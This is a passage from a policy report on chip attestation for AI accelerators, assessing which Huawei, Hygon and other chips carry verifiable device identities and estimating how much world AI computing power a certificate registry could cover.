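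An Ascend server can have separate roots of trust in each NPU, in the server's management controller, and in a TPM, if it has one (Huawei says only that Ascend servers are compatible with standard TPMs). A registry of accelerators needs the root in the NPU, because the other two, like the EPYC processor in an AMD server, can't authenticate the accelerators beside them.

Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, sends difficult requests to Huawei's cloud, where models run in the Ascend chips' protected mode. A cloud server must pass an attestation check before it receives the data. Huawei describes this check as "TPM-based" and doesn't say that the phone ever receives a report from an Ascend chip. A reader could easily confuse TPM-based attestation of the server with attestation by the chip.

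A confidential AI service running on Ascend chips would not prove that the chips have certificates. Huawei has developed a method called CoDA that connects accelerators to a confidential virtual machine even if they have no confidential-computing features. The Kunpeng processor provides the isolation, and the accelerator doesn't have to authenticate itself.

Huawei also says that several pieces of firmware on these servers have passed Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists one such certificate, valid from November 2022 to November 2027, for Huawei's management-controller software. The certificate applies to a software version, so every server running that version has the same one.

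### Which Ascend chips does the claim cover?

Huawei doesn't name a model when it describes the root of trust or the protected mode. At least three chip families are relevant, since *安装指南*, the installation guide for the programming tool Triton-Ascend, offers separate packages for the 910B, the 950PR and the A3 servers, which use the 910C. The white paper could describe all of them or only the newest.

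The protected mode is probably recent. In 2024, Huawei's researchers were still building one for the older Ascend 910A as an experiment.

In the white paper, Huawei describes the root of trust and the protected mode in the present tense, and the Celia example implies that some chips in service have both. But for checks across a data centre, Huawei writes that Huawei Cloud "will build" a distributed root of trust that verifies each NPU's hardware identity before it joins a confidential AI job. If that was still a plan in September 2025, Huawei Cloud may not have been routinely checking its own NPUs this way, so there isn't enough evidence to put them in the operator-verified grade with Google's Trillium.

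The Atlas 500 A2, a small device for use outside data centres, is the only Ascend product named in a public attestation package. The package, *ascend-secl*, is an unofficial remote-attestation library by wsy_openeuler, a contributor to openEuler, the open-source operating system that Huawei started. The library suggests that attestation on Ascend hardware has been more than a research project, but it doesn't show whether the 910B or 910C has the same feature.

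### What researchers had to add to the 910A

Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich have published two versions of a confidential-computing design for Ascend. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues published the first in *ASCEND-CC* (2024). Their later paper, *GUARDAIN*, describes a working prototype on an Ascend 910A.

Their aim was to protect an AI model and its users' data from whoever runs the server, without trusting the server's main processor. A job on the prototype runs as follows:

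1. The NPU measures its firmware as it starts up. A security module on the chip serves as the root of trust for attestation and for deriving keys.
2. The model's owner and the data's owner each set up a separate encrypted channel to the NPU, and send it the model and the data in encrypted form.
3. The NPU cuts off the host computer's access to the memory it is about to use.
4. It checks the list of tasks it has received, in case the host has slipped in an extra one, such as copying the model out.
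5. It decrypts the model and data, does the work, encrypts the results, and only then gives the host access to that memory again.

The team did this by modifying the firmware, driver and other software, without changing the hardware. The protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3 by 0.028% and a much smaller model by 0.91%.

The prototype implies that the 910A already had a security module that could serve as a root of trust, but that its ordinary firmware did not offer this kind of protected mode. It doesn't establish that Huawei put a unique, certified key in every 910A. The researchers assumed that the security module was trustworthy, which is reasonable for testing a way to isolate memory. A registry's operator would need to know what Huawei wrote into the module at the factory and whether the company kept a record.

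If Huawei did provision such keys, the prototype suggests that new firmware could add attestation to chips already in use. The design would also suit inspections, because an NPU that worked like the prototype could prove its identity in any server, whereas the documented check for an Nvidia H100 requires a main processor that supports confidential computing.

### Can an outsider check an Ascend chip?

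Huawei publishes root certificates with its Ascend tools for verifying software packages. Huawei's *CA Certificates* lists two, both used to check that nobody has altered a package during transmission. Huawei's Ascend Cert tool checks the signatures on packages and updates a revocation list. None of this would help an inspector identify a chip, because a genuine package installs equally well on any compatible chip.

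Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* (2025) tells customers how to check the signature and certificate chain on a report from a QingTian enclave, an isolated area inside a rented virtual machine. Huawei appears to have no equivalent public guide, root certificate or revocation service for its Ascend chips.

However, software for checking evidence from Ascend NPUs is public, which is more than AMD seems to offer for its Instinct GPUs. openEuler's *AGENTS.md*, a guide for developers, describes the Global Trust Authority, an open-source attestation service whose code carries Huawei's copyright notice. The service accepts evidence from Ascend NPUs, which the guide lists separately from evidence from TPMs, and has a component that validates the certificate chain behind an attestation key.

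The guide doesn't identify a root certificate for Ascend or list the models that work with the service. If each operator has to supply the root, an outsider would still have to get it from Huawei. Someone without the hardware could read the service's Ascend verification code to see which root it uses and what the report contains. With two 910Bs, they could then collect a report from each and compare the certificates. If the device certificates differ and lead to a genuine, public Huawei root, the 910B would move into the top grade.

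Until then, the 910B, 910C and 950 series belong in the vendor-claimed grade. The 910A belongs in the unsigned grade, although it plausibly holds a dormant key.

### Hygon publishes its root

Hygon makes server processors and a line of accelerators it calls DCUs. Its open-source library includes code that asks each DCU in a machine for a signed report and checks the result. According to Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs*, the check works like this:

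1. The verifier supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing, which serve as the nonce.
2. The software passes them to every DCU it finds and collects the reports.
3. It uses the chip ID in each report to obtain that chip's certificate and the Hygon certificate above it.
4. It confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
5. It follows the signatures from Hygon's root key to a signing key, from there to the chip's own key, and from that to the report.

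The certificates come from a Hygon server that looks them up by the chip's serial number, as Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* library shows. Hygon publishes the root certificate online and builds a copy into the library, so a verifier doesn't have to accept one from the machine's owner.

On this evidence, Hygon's DCUs meet all the conditions for the publicly verifiable grade. The certificate service resembles the one AMD runs for its EPYC processors, probably because Hygon's early processors used a design licensed from AMD.

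The main weakness is that Hygon doesn't say in the code which DCU models can produce a report. Older models may lack the key, or the firmware to use it. The certificate format has fields for a firmware version, a public key and identifiers, but none for a product model. To add up computing power, a registry would have to get the model from another part of the report or from Hygon's sales records. A published result from a DCU in an ordinary server would make the evidence much stronger.

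Unlike Nvidia's verifier, the checking function doesn't look up whether Hygon has revoked a certificate or compare the chip's firmware with approved versions. A registry could add the firmware comparison if Hygon published reference values.

Hygon signs with SM2, a Chinese national standard based on elliptic curves. This is a minor obstacle because widely used cryptographic software such as OpenSSL supports SM2.

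### The other Chinese makers

It is not yet known what identities the accelerators from Cambricon, Baidu (Kunlun), Alibaba's chip company T-Head, Moore Threads and Biren carry. Grading them would require searching each company's Chinese-language driver code and security manuals for a call that returns a certificate and for a published root. The search is worthwhile because the decisive evidence for Hygon was in source code. Until someone has done it, these chips should stay ungraded rather than be listed as having no identity.

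Alibaba Cloud's guide to setting up confidential computing with accelerators, *构建异构机密计算环境*, has users install Nvidia's drivers and put an Nvidia GPU into its ready state. Alibaba therefore relies on Nvidia's chips for at least one such service. T-Head's chips might still have keys that Alibaba uses internally or documents elsewhere.

Chinese researchers have also worked on accelerators that can't authenticate themselves. In *一种对异构计算设备进行安全认证、密钥交换的方法及装置*, a patent application from the Southern University of Science and Technology and an affiliate of the payments company Ant Group, 侯, 闫 and colleagues (2025) describe sealing an accelerator card in a casing with a separate security chip. A sensor records whether anyone has opened the casing, and the security chip signs a report that includes this record. The signing key would identify the security chip rather than the accelerator, as with Google's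 Titan beside a TPU, but the sensor would make it harder to swap the accelerator unnoticed. The application is not evidence that anyone sells such a device.

State certification can't replace a signed identity for each chip. BestHub's *Nine Domestic AI Chips Earn Top‑Tier Security Certification*, a repost and so a weak source, reports that two Chinese government centres have approved nine AI chips for sensitive projects, including two each from Huawei and Alibaba. The approval covers a model, such as the Ascend 310, so it would not help anyone tell one Ascend 310 from another.

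| Chip | Evidence of a key in the chip | Public root certificate | Public checking software | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | Researchers used an on-chip security module as the root of trust | None found | None found | Unsigned, though a key is plausible |
| Ascend 910B, 910C and 950 series | Huawei claims an identity for Ascend chips without naming models | None found | openEuler's service lists Ascend, but not the models | Vendor-claimed |
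| Hygon DCU | Hygon's code retrieves signed reports and a certificate for each chip | Yes | Yes | Publicly verifiable, but the models are unknown |
| Cambricon, Kunlun, T-Head, Moore Threads and Biren | Not established | Not established | Not established | Ungraded |

### Whose root would a shared registry accept?

Registry operators would need little technical work to accept Hygon's root, because verification software already handles evidence from both Chinese and Western chips. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* lists Hygon's processors with those of Intel, AMD and Arm among the hardware that Trustee, an open-source attestation service, can check.

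A company that uses Trustee decides for itself whether to trust Hygon, and if it is wrong, the harm falls mostly on that company. In a shared registry, every member depends on every root the registry accepts. A maker that wanted to help its government cheat could put each key in two chips. A data centre with 2,000 accelerators could then declare 1,000, and any chip an inspector picked would match an entry. The inspector would discover this only by counting the chips or by happening to challenge both chips in a pair. Nvidia could do the same, so Chinese officials would have as much reason to worry about an American root as American officials would about a Chinese one.

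A registry also needs the maker's continued cooperation after accepting its root certificate. A verifier checking a Hygon chip for the first time needs the chip's certificate, which by default comes from Hygon's server. If Hygon blocked foreign access to the server, a registry could still check chips whose certificates it had saved, but would have trouble adding new ones. Huawei appears not to have published an Ascend root certificate that a registry could accept.

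In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, slides for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, Huawei engineers Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that a verifier in one organisation's domain may need certificates or reference values from another's. Connecting the two domains directly is often infeasible for operational and policy reasons, so they propose a way to publish this material for verifiers in different domains to reuse. That would make a Huawei root easier to obtain, but an American official would still have to decide whether to believe what Huawei had signed with it.

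Governments could instead split the checking. IETF's *RATS Many-Verifiers* (2026), a draft standard, describes several verifiers that each examine part of a system and combine their results. A Chinese verifier could check Ascend chips and an American one Nvidia's, and Huawei would not have to reveal its root to foreigners. But each government would see only the other's result, which is little better than an operator-verified identity if it distrusts the other. With published roots and access to the chips, each government could check the signatures itself.

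A foreign registry has no obvious way to make Huawei publish a root, but the Chinese government probably does. BestHub reports that chips without the state's security certificate are already shut out of core national projects. If that is right, Beijing could require Huawei to publish a root before granting the certificate.

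## How much of the world's AI computing power could a certificate registry cover?

At the end of 2025, chips with publicly verifiable identities made up about 65% of the world's AI computing power. The figure rises to about 80% if a registry also accepts chips that only their operators can check, and to about 86% if it also accepts identities supported only by the maker's claims. These are upper limits, since owners may not register every chip that holds a certificate.

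The calculation combines each chip's grade with sales estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Plausible errors in the sales estimates change the results by only a few percentage points, but a wrong grade for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 could cut the 65% to as little as 23%.

### How chip sales become H100-equivalents

Chipmakers rarely say how many accelerators they sell, so researchers mostly estimate sales from revenue. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports from data-centre computing hardware. It splits this among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips. At roughly $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 chips.

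Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI work, by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 300,000 Blackwell chips come to about 750,000 H100-equivalents. An A100 counts as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15.

These figures are based on the chips' rated speeds. Two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in practice because of their memory or software, so a registry that covers 65% of H100-equivalents does not necessarily cover 65% of the useful work.

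Epoch AI uses different methods for the other makers:

- For Google, it starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and estimates how much of it came from Google and what each TPU generation cost.
- For AMD, it estimates how much of the company's data-centre revenue came from Instinct GPUs, because AMD reports them together with its server processors.
- For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's own statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in early 2026.
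- For Huawei, it combines the estimates of outside analysts.
- For Cambricon, which Epoch AI added later, it uses the number of units in the company's annual report.

Most of the published 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, partly because they can be checked against the company's own statements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

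The Amazon figures are the weakest. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon gave its own number. The older figure is still in the table of sales by model, so anyone who adds up that table will overestimate Amazon's capacity.

### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI thinks chips from the makers it doesn't count probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. These makers include Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel once aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, so it probably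 missed that target.

Hygon is also missing. Its accelerators have a published root certificate, so including them would slightly raise the publicly verifiable share. Most of the other missing makers would lower that share if they were included.

The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Almost all the earlier chips lack a publicly verifiable identity, so omitting them makes coverage look a little better than it is. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, which are mostly old, and this makes coverage look worse. Both errors are small because sales have grown so fast.

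Epoch AI has little information on sales of Nvidia's L40, an Ada card with no known signed identity. It sets them to zero, so its H100 estimate includes the L40's revenue. One analyst expected that revenue to be $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At that year's H100 prices, this would add between 65,000 and 100,000 H100s that don't exist, or at most 0.5% of the world total.

Gaming cards are the hardest omission to judge, because there appears to be no sound estimate of how much computing power they hold or how much of it people use for AI. Close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue came from data centres, so gaming, workstation and car chips together brought in little more than 10%. But gaming cards offer more arithmetic per dollar than data-centre chips, so their share of peak speed could be well above their share of revenue. They are much less suitable for large AI jobs, however. Leaving them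 out is better than guessing, but a registry of data-centre chips would miss them entirely.

Finally, the figures count chips sold, including some not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months.

### The calculation

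Let $s_m$ be the share of world capacity held by chip model $m$, and let $g_m$ be 1 if the registry accepts that model's grade of identity and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is then

$$C = \sum_m s_m\, g_m$$

The shares come from adding up the sales in Epoch AI's table of chip models. The table stops partway through the last quarter of 2025 for Nvidia and Google, and at the end of September for AMD. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives all three makers' full-quarter totals in the same unit, including 2.96 million for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google. The figures below split each total among models in proportion to the maker's latest available sales. They also use the corrected number of Trainium2 chips and the middle of Epoch AI's range of 200,000 to 1 million for Amazon's older chips.

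| Chips | Number (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of capacity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | 3.4 | 8.58 | 42.0% | Publicly verifiable |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 6.0 | 4.72 | 23.1% | Publicly verifiable |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.6% | Vendor-claimed |
| Google Trillium and Ironwood | 3.0 | 2.96 | 14.5% | Operator-verified |
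| Google TPU v5p, v5e and earlier | 3.3 | 0.82 | 4.0% | Unsigned |
| AMD MI350 series | 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.2% | Vendor-claimed |
| Older AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 0.99 | 4.8% | Unsigned |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.0 | 1.03 | 5.1% | Unsigned |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.3 | 0.71 | 3.5% | Vendor-claimed |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2% | Ungraded, counted as 0 |
| Total | 21.0 | 20.4 | 100% | |

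Nvidia chips make up about 67% of the total, Google's 18%, AMD's 6%, Amazon's 5% and Huawei's a little over 3%. The Nvidia and Google figures are consistent with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts Nvidia's sales at over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and Google's TPUs at 3.7 million.

A registry that accepts only publicly verifiable identities covers Blackwell and Hopper:

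$$42.0\% + 23.1\% \approx 65\%$$

Google's two recent TPUs add 14.5 percentage points, bringing the total to about 80%. The A100 and A800, AMD's MI350 series and Huawei's Ascend chips add another 6.3 points, bringing it to about 86%. The remaining 14% is mainly Amazon's chips, older AMD GPUs and older TPUs.

Removing the chips older than Hopper hardly changes Nvidia's total. The A100 and A800 together account for 0.32 million of the 13.6 million H100-equivalents, because Nvidia sold only about a million of them in the period and each has about a third of an H100's computing power.

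A registry can probably check Hopper chips only if their owners switch on confidential computing. If they refuse, the registry can check only Blackwell chips, which make up 42% of world capacity.

### How far one doubtful grade moves the result

Several of the grades are uncertain. Each row of the next table changes one grade, or adds the missing makers, and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Publicly verifiable only | With operator-verified | With vendor-claimed |
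|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 80% | 86% |
| The check does not work on GB200 and GB300 | 23% at the lowest | 38% at the lowest | 86% |
| Google publishes a root and a tool for Trillium and Ironwood | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Trillium's key turns out not to identify the chip | 65% | 67% | 73% |
| Each Trainium2 has a key that Amazon checks | 65% | 84% | 90% |
| Huawei publishes a root that works for the 910B and 910C | 69% | 83% | 86% |
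| AMD claims an identity for the MI300X, MI300A and MI325X | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| The A100 and A800 hold no usable key | 65% | 80% | 84% |
| The missing makers hold 10% of capacity, none of it certified | 59% | 72% | 77% |

The GB200 and GB300 matter so much because Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in these systems. Epoch AI describes the 72-GPU NVL72 rack as the overwhelmingly popular version. It doesn't give the systems' exact share of Blackwell sales, so the table shows the lowest possible result, which assumes they contain every Blackwell chip. A failure on these products is unlikely, but a single published run on an NVL72 rack would make the grade more certain for up to 42% of the world's AI computing power.

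After that, the most useful new evidence would come from Google. If the keys already identify individual TPUs, Google could raise the strictest count by about 14 percentage points by publishing a root certificate and a checking tool, without changing any chips. The main doubt is about Trillium, which alone accounts for nearly 13% of world capacity, because its key is most likely in a separate Titan chip.

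Full public verification of Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend chips would raise the strictest count by only 8 percentage points.

Errors in the sales figures have smaller effects. Using Huang's count of 3 million Blackwell GPUs instead of Epoch AI's lower count raises the strictest result from 65% to 67%. Varying Google's TPU capacity across its 90% range, from 3.1 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, gives results between 63% and 67%. The old estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would have given 63%.

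### Counting chips instead of capacity

Coverage is lower if every chip counts equally. About 45% of the roughly 21 million accelerators had publicly verifiable identities. Adding the operator-verified chips raises the share to 59%, and adding the vendor-claimed ones as well raises it to 70%.

The drop comes from older and smaller chips. Google had about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips, which were 11% of all accelerators but only 2% of the computing power. Blackwell chips were 16% of accelerators and 42% of the computing power. Some weak chips have good certificates. All 1.5 million H20s could go into a registry, but they were 7% of accelerators and only about 1% of the computing power.

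Computing capacity is the better measure for a government that wants to know who could train a very large model. The number of chips matters more for planning inspections, because a v5e takes as long to inspect as a B300 with nearly thirteen times its computing power. The chip count also matters for export enforcement, since a smuggler can make up for weaker chips by moving more of them.

### Who owns the chips

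Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A registry could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with these five companies.

These companies also own most of the chips that a registry can't check. Google's older TPUs and Amazon's chips make up nearly two-thirds of the capacity with no accepted identity of any grade. Much of the rest is older AMD GPUs, and Epoch AI relies on estimates that attribute most of AMD's Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft.

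Owners other than the five companies had about 5.9 million H100-equivalents. Huawei chips made up about 0.7 million of that, and Nvidia chips made up most of the rest. So certificates work best among the many smaller owners, whom an official would otherwise find hardest to track. The gaps are mostly at a few large American companies that publish audited accounts and run very visible data centres. This is convenient for an American government, at least. A foreign government would have more reason to worry about the gaps, because it has less power over those companies.

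China is quite different. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Among the chips that Nvidia designed for China and those that Huawei and Cambricon made, only the H20s and H800s, about 30% of capacity, had a publicly verifiable identity at the end of 2025. Including the identities that vendors claim for Huawei's chips and the A800 would raise the figure to about 97%, so how much a registry could cover in China depends mostly on whether Huawei publishes a root certificate.

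This 30% leaves out ordinary A100s that China bought before the export rules, and including them would lower it. Including smuggled chips, which it also omits, would probably raise it, because smugglers have good reason to prefer Hopper and Blackwell. But a smuggled chip with a certificate doesn't help the registry unless an inspector gets to challenge the chip.

### Coverage of the leading AI developers

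World totals include chips that run advertising systems and scientific models. If a registry is meant to oversee the most capable AI models, the chips that the leading developers use matter more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or a little under 40% of the capacity then running.

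The estimates don't list chip models, but they say enough about each developer's mix to work out rough coverage.

| Developer | Capacity used (millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% range) | Main chips | Publicly verifiable | With operator-verified added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nvidia | 94–100% | 94–100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | TPU, perhaps some Nvidia | 0–25% | 78–84% |
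| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Trainium2, Nvidia and TPU | 0–54% | At most 54% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia and AMD | About 80% | About 80% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

OpenAI rents nearly all its capacity, and most of it is Nvidia hardware, which may still include some A100s. Its fleet came to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Even if all those chips were A100s and are still running, they would make up only about 6% of its computing power at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's figure is less certain, but Epoch AI treats it as an owner of Nvidia chips, and the company was founded in 2023, when Nvidia was already selling Hopper chips in volume.

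Google owned about 3.7 million H100-equivalents of TPUs and 1.2 million of Nvidia chips. If DeepMind used the two in those proportions, the Nvidia share, about a quarter of its capacity, would be publicly verifiable. But Epoch AI says DeepMind mainly uses TPUs, so the verifiable share is probably closer to zero. About 78% of Google's TPU capacity is Trillium or Ironwood, so coverage rises sharply if the registry accepts Google's own checks. An outside inspector would then rely on Google for most of what they learned about DeepMind.

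Anthropic rents from several cloud companies and is the hardest of the five to cover. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 used about 52% of the electrical power in its fleet. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100-equivalents, while a megawatt of Nvidia chips or TPUs provides about 977. Out of each megawatt, then, Trainium2 supplies

$$0.52 \times 754 \approx 392$$

H100-equivalents, and the other chips supply

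$$0.48 \times 977 \approx 469$$

Trainium2 was therefore about 46% of Anthropic's capacity, and a registry can cover at most the other 54%. Epoch AI doesn't separate Nvidia chips from TPUs in that 54%, because they are about equally efficient, so the publicly verifiable share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 54%. Trainium2's share of the power is also uncertain. The upper limit on coverage would be about 71% if that share was 35%, and about 36% if it was 70%.

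Meta's fleet was about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD, excluding its own MTIA chips. Most of the AMD share was probably MI300X and similar GPUs, which carry no known signed identity. The table assumes Meta's AI lab uses the same mix as the rest of the company. That may be wrong, since Meta could use its AMD chips to recommend posts and advertisements and its Nvidia chips to train models.

Between 50% and 68% of the five developers' combined capacity was publicly verifiable, which is close to the world figure, but the share varied widely between developers. A registry limited to publicly verifiable chips could cover nearly all the capacity that OpenAI and SpaceXAI use, and possibly almost none of what DeepMind or Anthropic uses. If governments used it to enforce a limit on computing power, they could verify compliance at some developers but would have to trust what the others reported, and the verifiable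 developers could reasonably object to that.

### New chips will soon outnumber the old ones

The stock of AI chips grows so quickly that today's chips will soon be a small part of it. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity was doubling every seven months. At that rate, everything installed today would be only about 9% of the stock in two years:

$$2^{-24/7} \approx 0.09$$

Growth has since been slower. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will make up about 16% of the total in two years. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, which gives about 15%. That growth also means that the chips in the main table, which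 covers sales to the end of 2025, already make up less than half of the capacity bought by December 2026.

Rapid growth in computing power helps a registry that starts with new chips. Chips with no accepted identity made up 14% of total capacity at the end of 2025. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, those same chips would make up only about 2% of it at the end of 2027, even if none were retired. It therefore matters much more whether AMD and Amazon put accepted identities in their next chips than whether they ever provide certificates for chips they have already sold.

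Old chips' share of the total falls more slowly when a registry counts chips instead of computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. Somala and You (2026) found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

### The effect of TPUs and other in-house chips

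Fast turnover improves coverage only if the new chips have identities that a registry accepts. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, coverage in two years is roughly

$$C_{2027} = 0.16 \times C_{2025} + 0.84 \times c_{\text{new}}$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ is the covered share of the capacity sold in 2026 and 2027. So the result depends mostly on who sells the next generation of chips.

Google's share of the capacity sold each year rose from about 14% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. The publicly verifiable share didn't fall, because Nvidia's share stayed at about 65%. Google gained mainly at the expense of AMD, whose share fell from about 11% to 5%, and few of AMD's chips had even a claimed identity. The growth of TPUs in those two years therefore increased the share of new capacity that a registry could cover if it accepted Google's own checks, without reducing the share it could cover if it didn't.

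It is unclear whether that will continue. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If total sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million a quarter in late 2025, they reached about 9 million that quarter. TPUs then made up about 22% of the total, roughly the same share as at the end of 2025, so the sudden doubling may be a recovery from a weak spring rather than the start of a steep rise.

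The commitments for later years are larger. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. If that figure counts only the power of the computing equipment, and the TPUs are as efficient as Google's existing ones, this is about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or three times all the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. OpenAI's coverage, now near 100%, is also likely to fall, because Broadcom has begun shipping the first chip OpenAI designed for itself, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Nothing is yet known about whether this chip carries a device identity, or what kind.

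Suppose Nvidia's share of new capacity falls to 50% in 2026 and 2027, while TPUs rise to 35%. If every new Nvidia chip is publicly verifiable and no new TPU is, coverage at the end of 2027 is

$$0.16 \times 65\% + 0.84 \times 50\% \approx 52\%$$

If Google makes the new TPUs publicly verifiable too, coverage is about 82%. In this scenario, Google's decision about one root certificate and one checking tool changes coverage by about 30 percentage points, twice as much as it would have at the end of 2025.

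Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, could have an equally large effect. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, but has since begun shipping the chip. Rubin is still in the vendor-claimed grade, though close to the top grade. If Nvidia kept 65% of new sales, half of those sales were Rubin, and nobody confirmed that outsiders can check the chip, publicly verifiable coverage would fall to about 38% by the end of 2027. Nvidia could prevent this fairly easily by publishing firmware versions and working commands for Rubin, as it did for the B200.

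## What would it take to put certified chips on a register, and what could be done about the rest?

To register a chip that has a certificate, somebody has to fetch the certificate, challenge the chip, record its owner and location, and challenge it again later. No government appears to do this yet. The closest working system is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about 1% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had sold by the end of 2025.

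### Enrolling one chip

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys a server with eight B200s and the American government wants them on a register. Enrolment could work like this:

1. The registry sends the company a nonce.
2. The company's administrator runs Nvidia's collection software with that nonce, which returns a signed report and certificates for each GPU.
3. The registry checks the answers and files each chip under its device identity certificate.
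4. The registry adds the owner, the address and the papers that support them, such as an invoice and an export licence.
5. It sends a new nonce at regular intervals, and again whenever a chip changes hands.

Nvidia's existing tools cover the technical part. According to Nvidia, its nvattest program can check evidence saved to a file on another machine, so a data centre with no internet connection could take part. An inspector would bring the nonce in on paper and carry the evidence out on a memory stick. The evidence proves only that the chip responded at some point after the inspector chose the nonce, so the registry should set a short deadline for returning it.

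Recording a chip's owner and location is harder, because nothing the chip signs shows either. Nvidia's sales records help, but chips often change hands afterwards. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation for smuggling GPUs into China, was reportedly on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list from June 2025. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A registry would therefore need both the buyer and the seller to report every transfer, as many countries require for cars.

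The more often the registry repeats the challenge, the sooner it detects a missing chip. If a chip disappears at a random moment between two challenges, the next one comes half an interval later on average, which is twelve hours if challenges are daily and six months if they are yearly.

| Step | Nvidia | The owner | A cloud tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a signed answer from the chip | Only through software that somebody installs on the server | Yes | Yes, with administrator rights on the machine |
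| Check the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record who owns the chip | Knows the first buyer | Yes | Knows the cloud company, which may itself be renting |
| Record where the chip is | Can estimate it | Yes | Usually knows only what the cloud company says |
| Repeat the challenge | While the software stays installed | Yes | Until the rental ends |

A tenant and an owner could both enrol the same chip. The registry would notice, because both entries would have the same device certificate.

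### Could the maker hand over a list?

Nvidia signs a certificate for each of these chips in the factory, so it very probably has a record of every one. It could give those records to a registry without handling the chips.

Nvidia already runs a public web service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, which it says provides the certificates it uses for attestation. It is unclear whether the service holds each chip's own certificate or only those of the certificate authorities above it in the chain. AMD and Hygon run services that return certificates for individual chips, but the user has to know which chip to ask about. A registry would need a full list of chips to include those that nobody has reported.

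Suppose Nvidia issued 10,000 certificates for chips it shipped to one region, and owners there have registered 9,200 of them. Officials can then ask about the other 800, which they would not know existed without Nvidia's list of certificates. Some will be spares, in a warehouse, or broken, and some may be in China.

That would have been useful in December 2026, when Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the hearings' most important aim was to find out how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies. Huang could not or would not say. A list of certificates together with a register would have put an upper limit on the number, though the list alone would not have answered the question.

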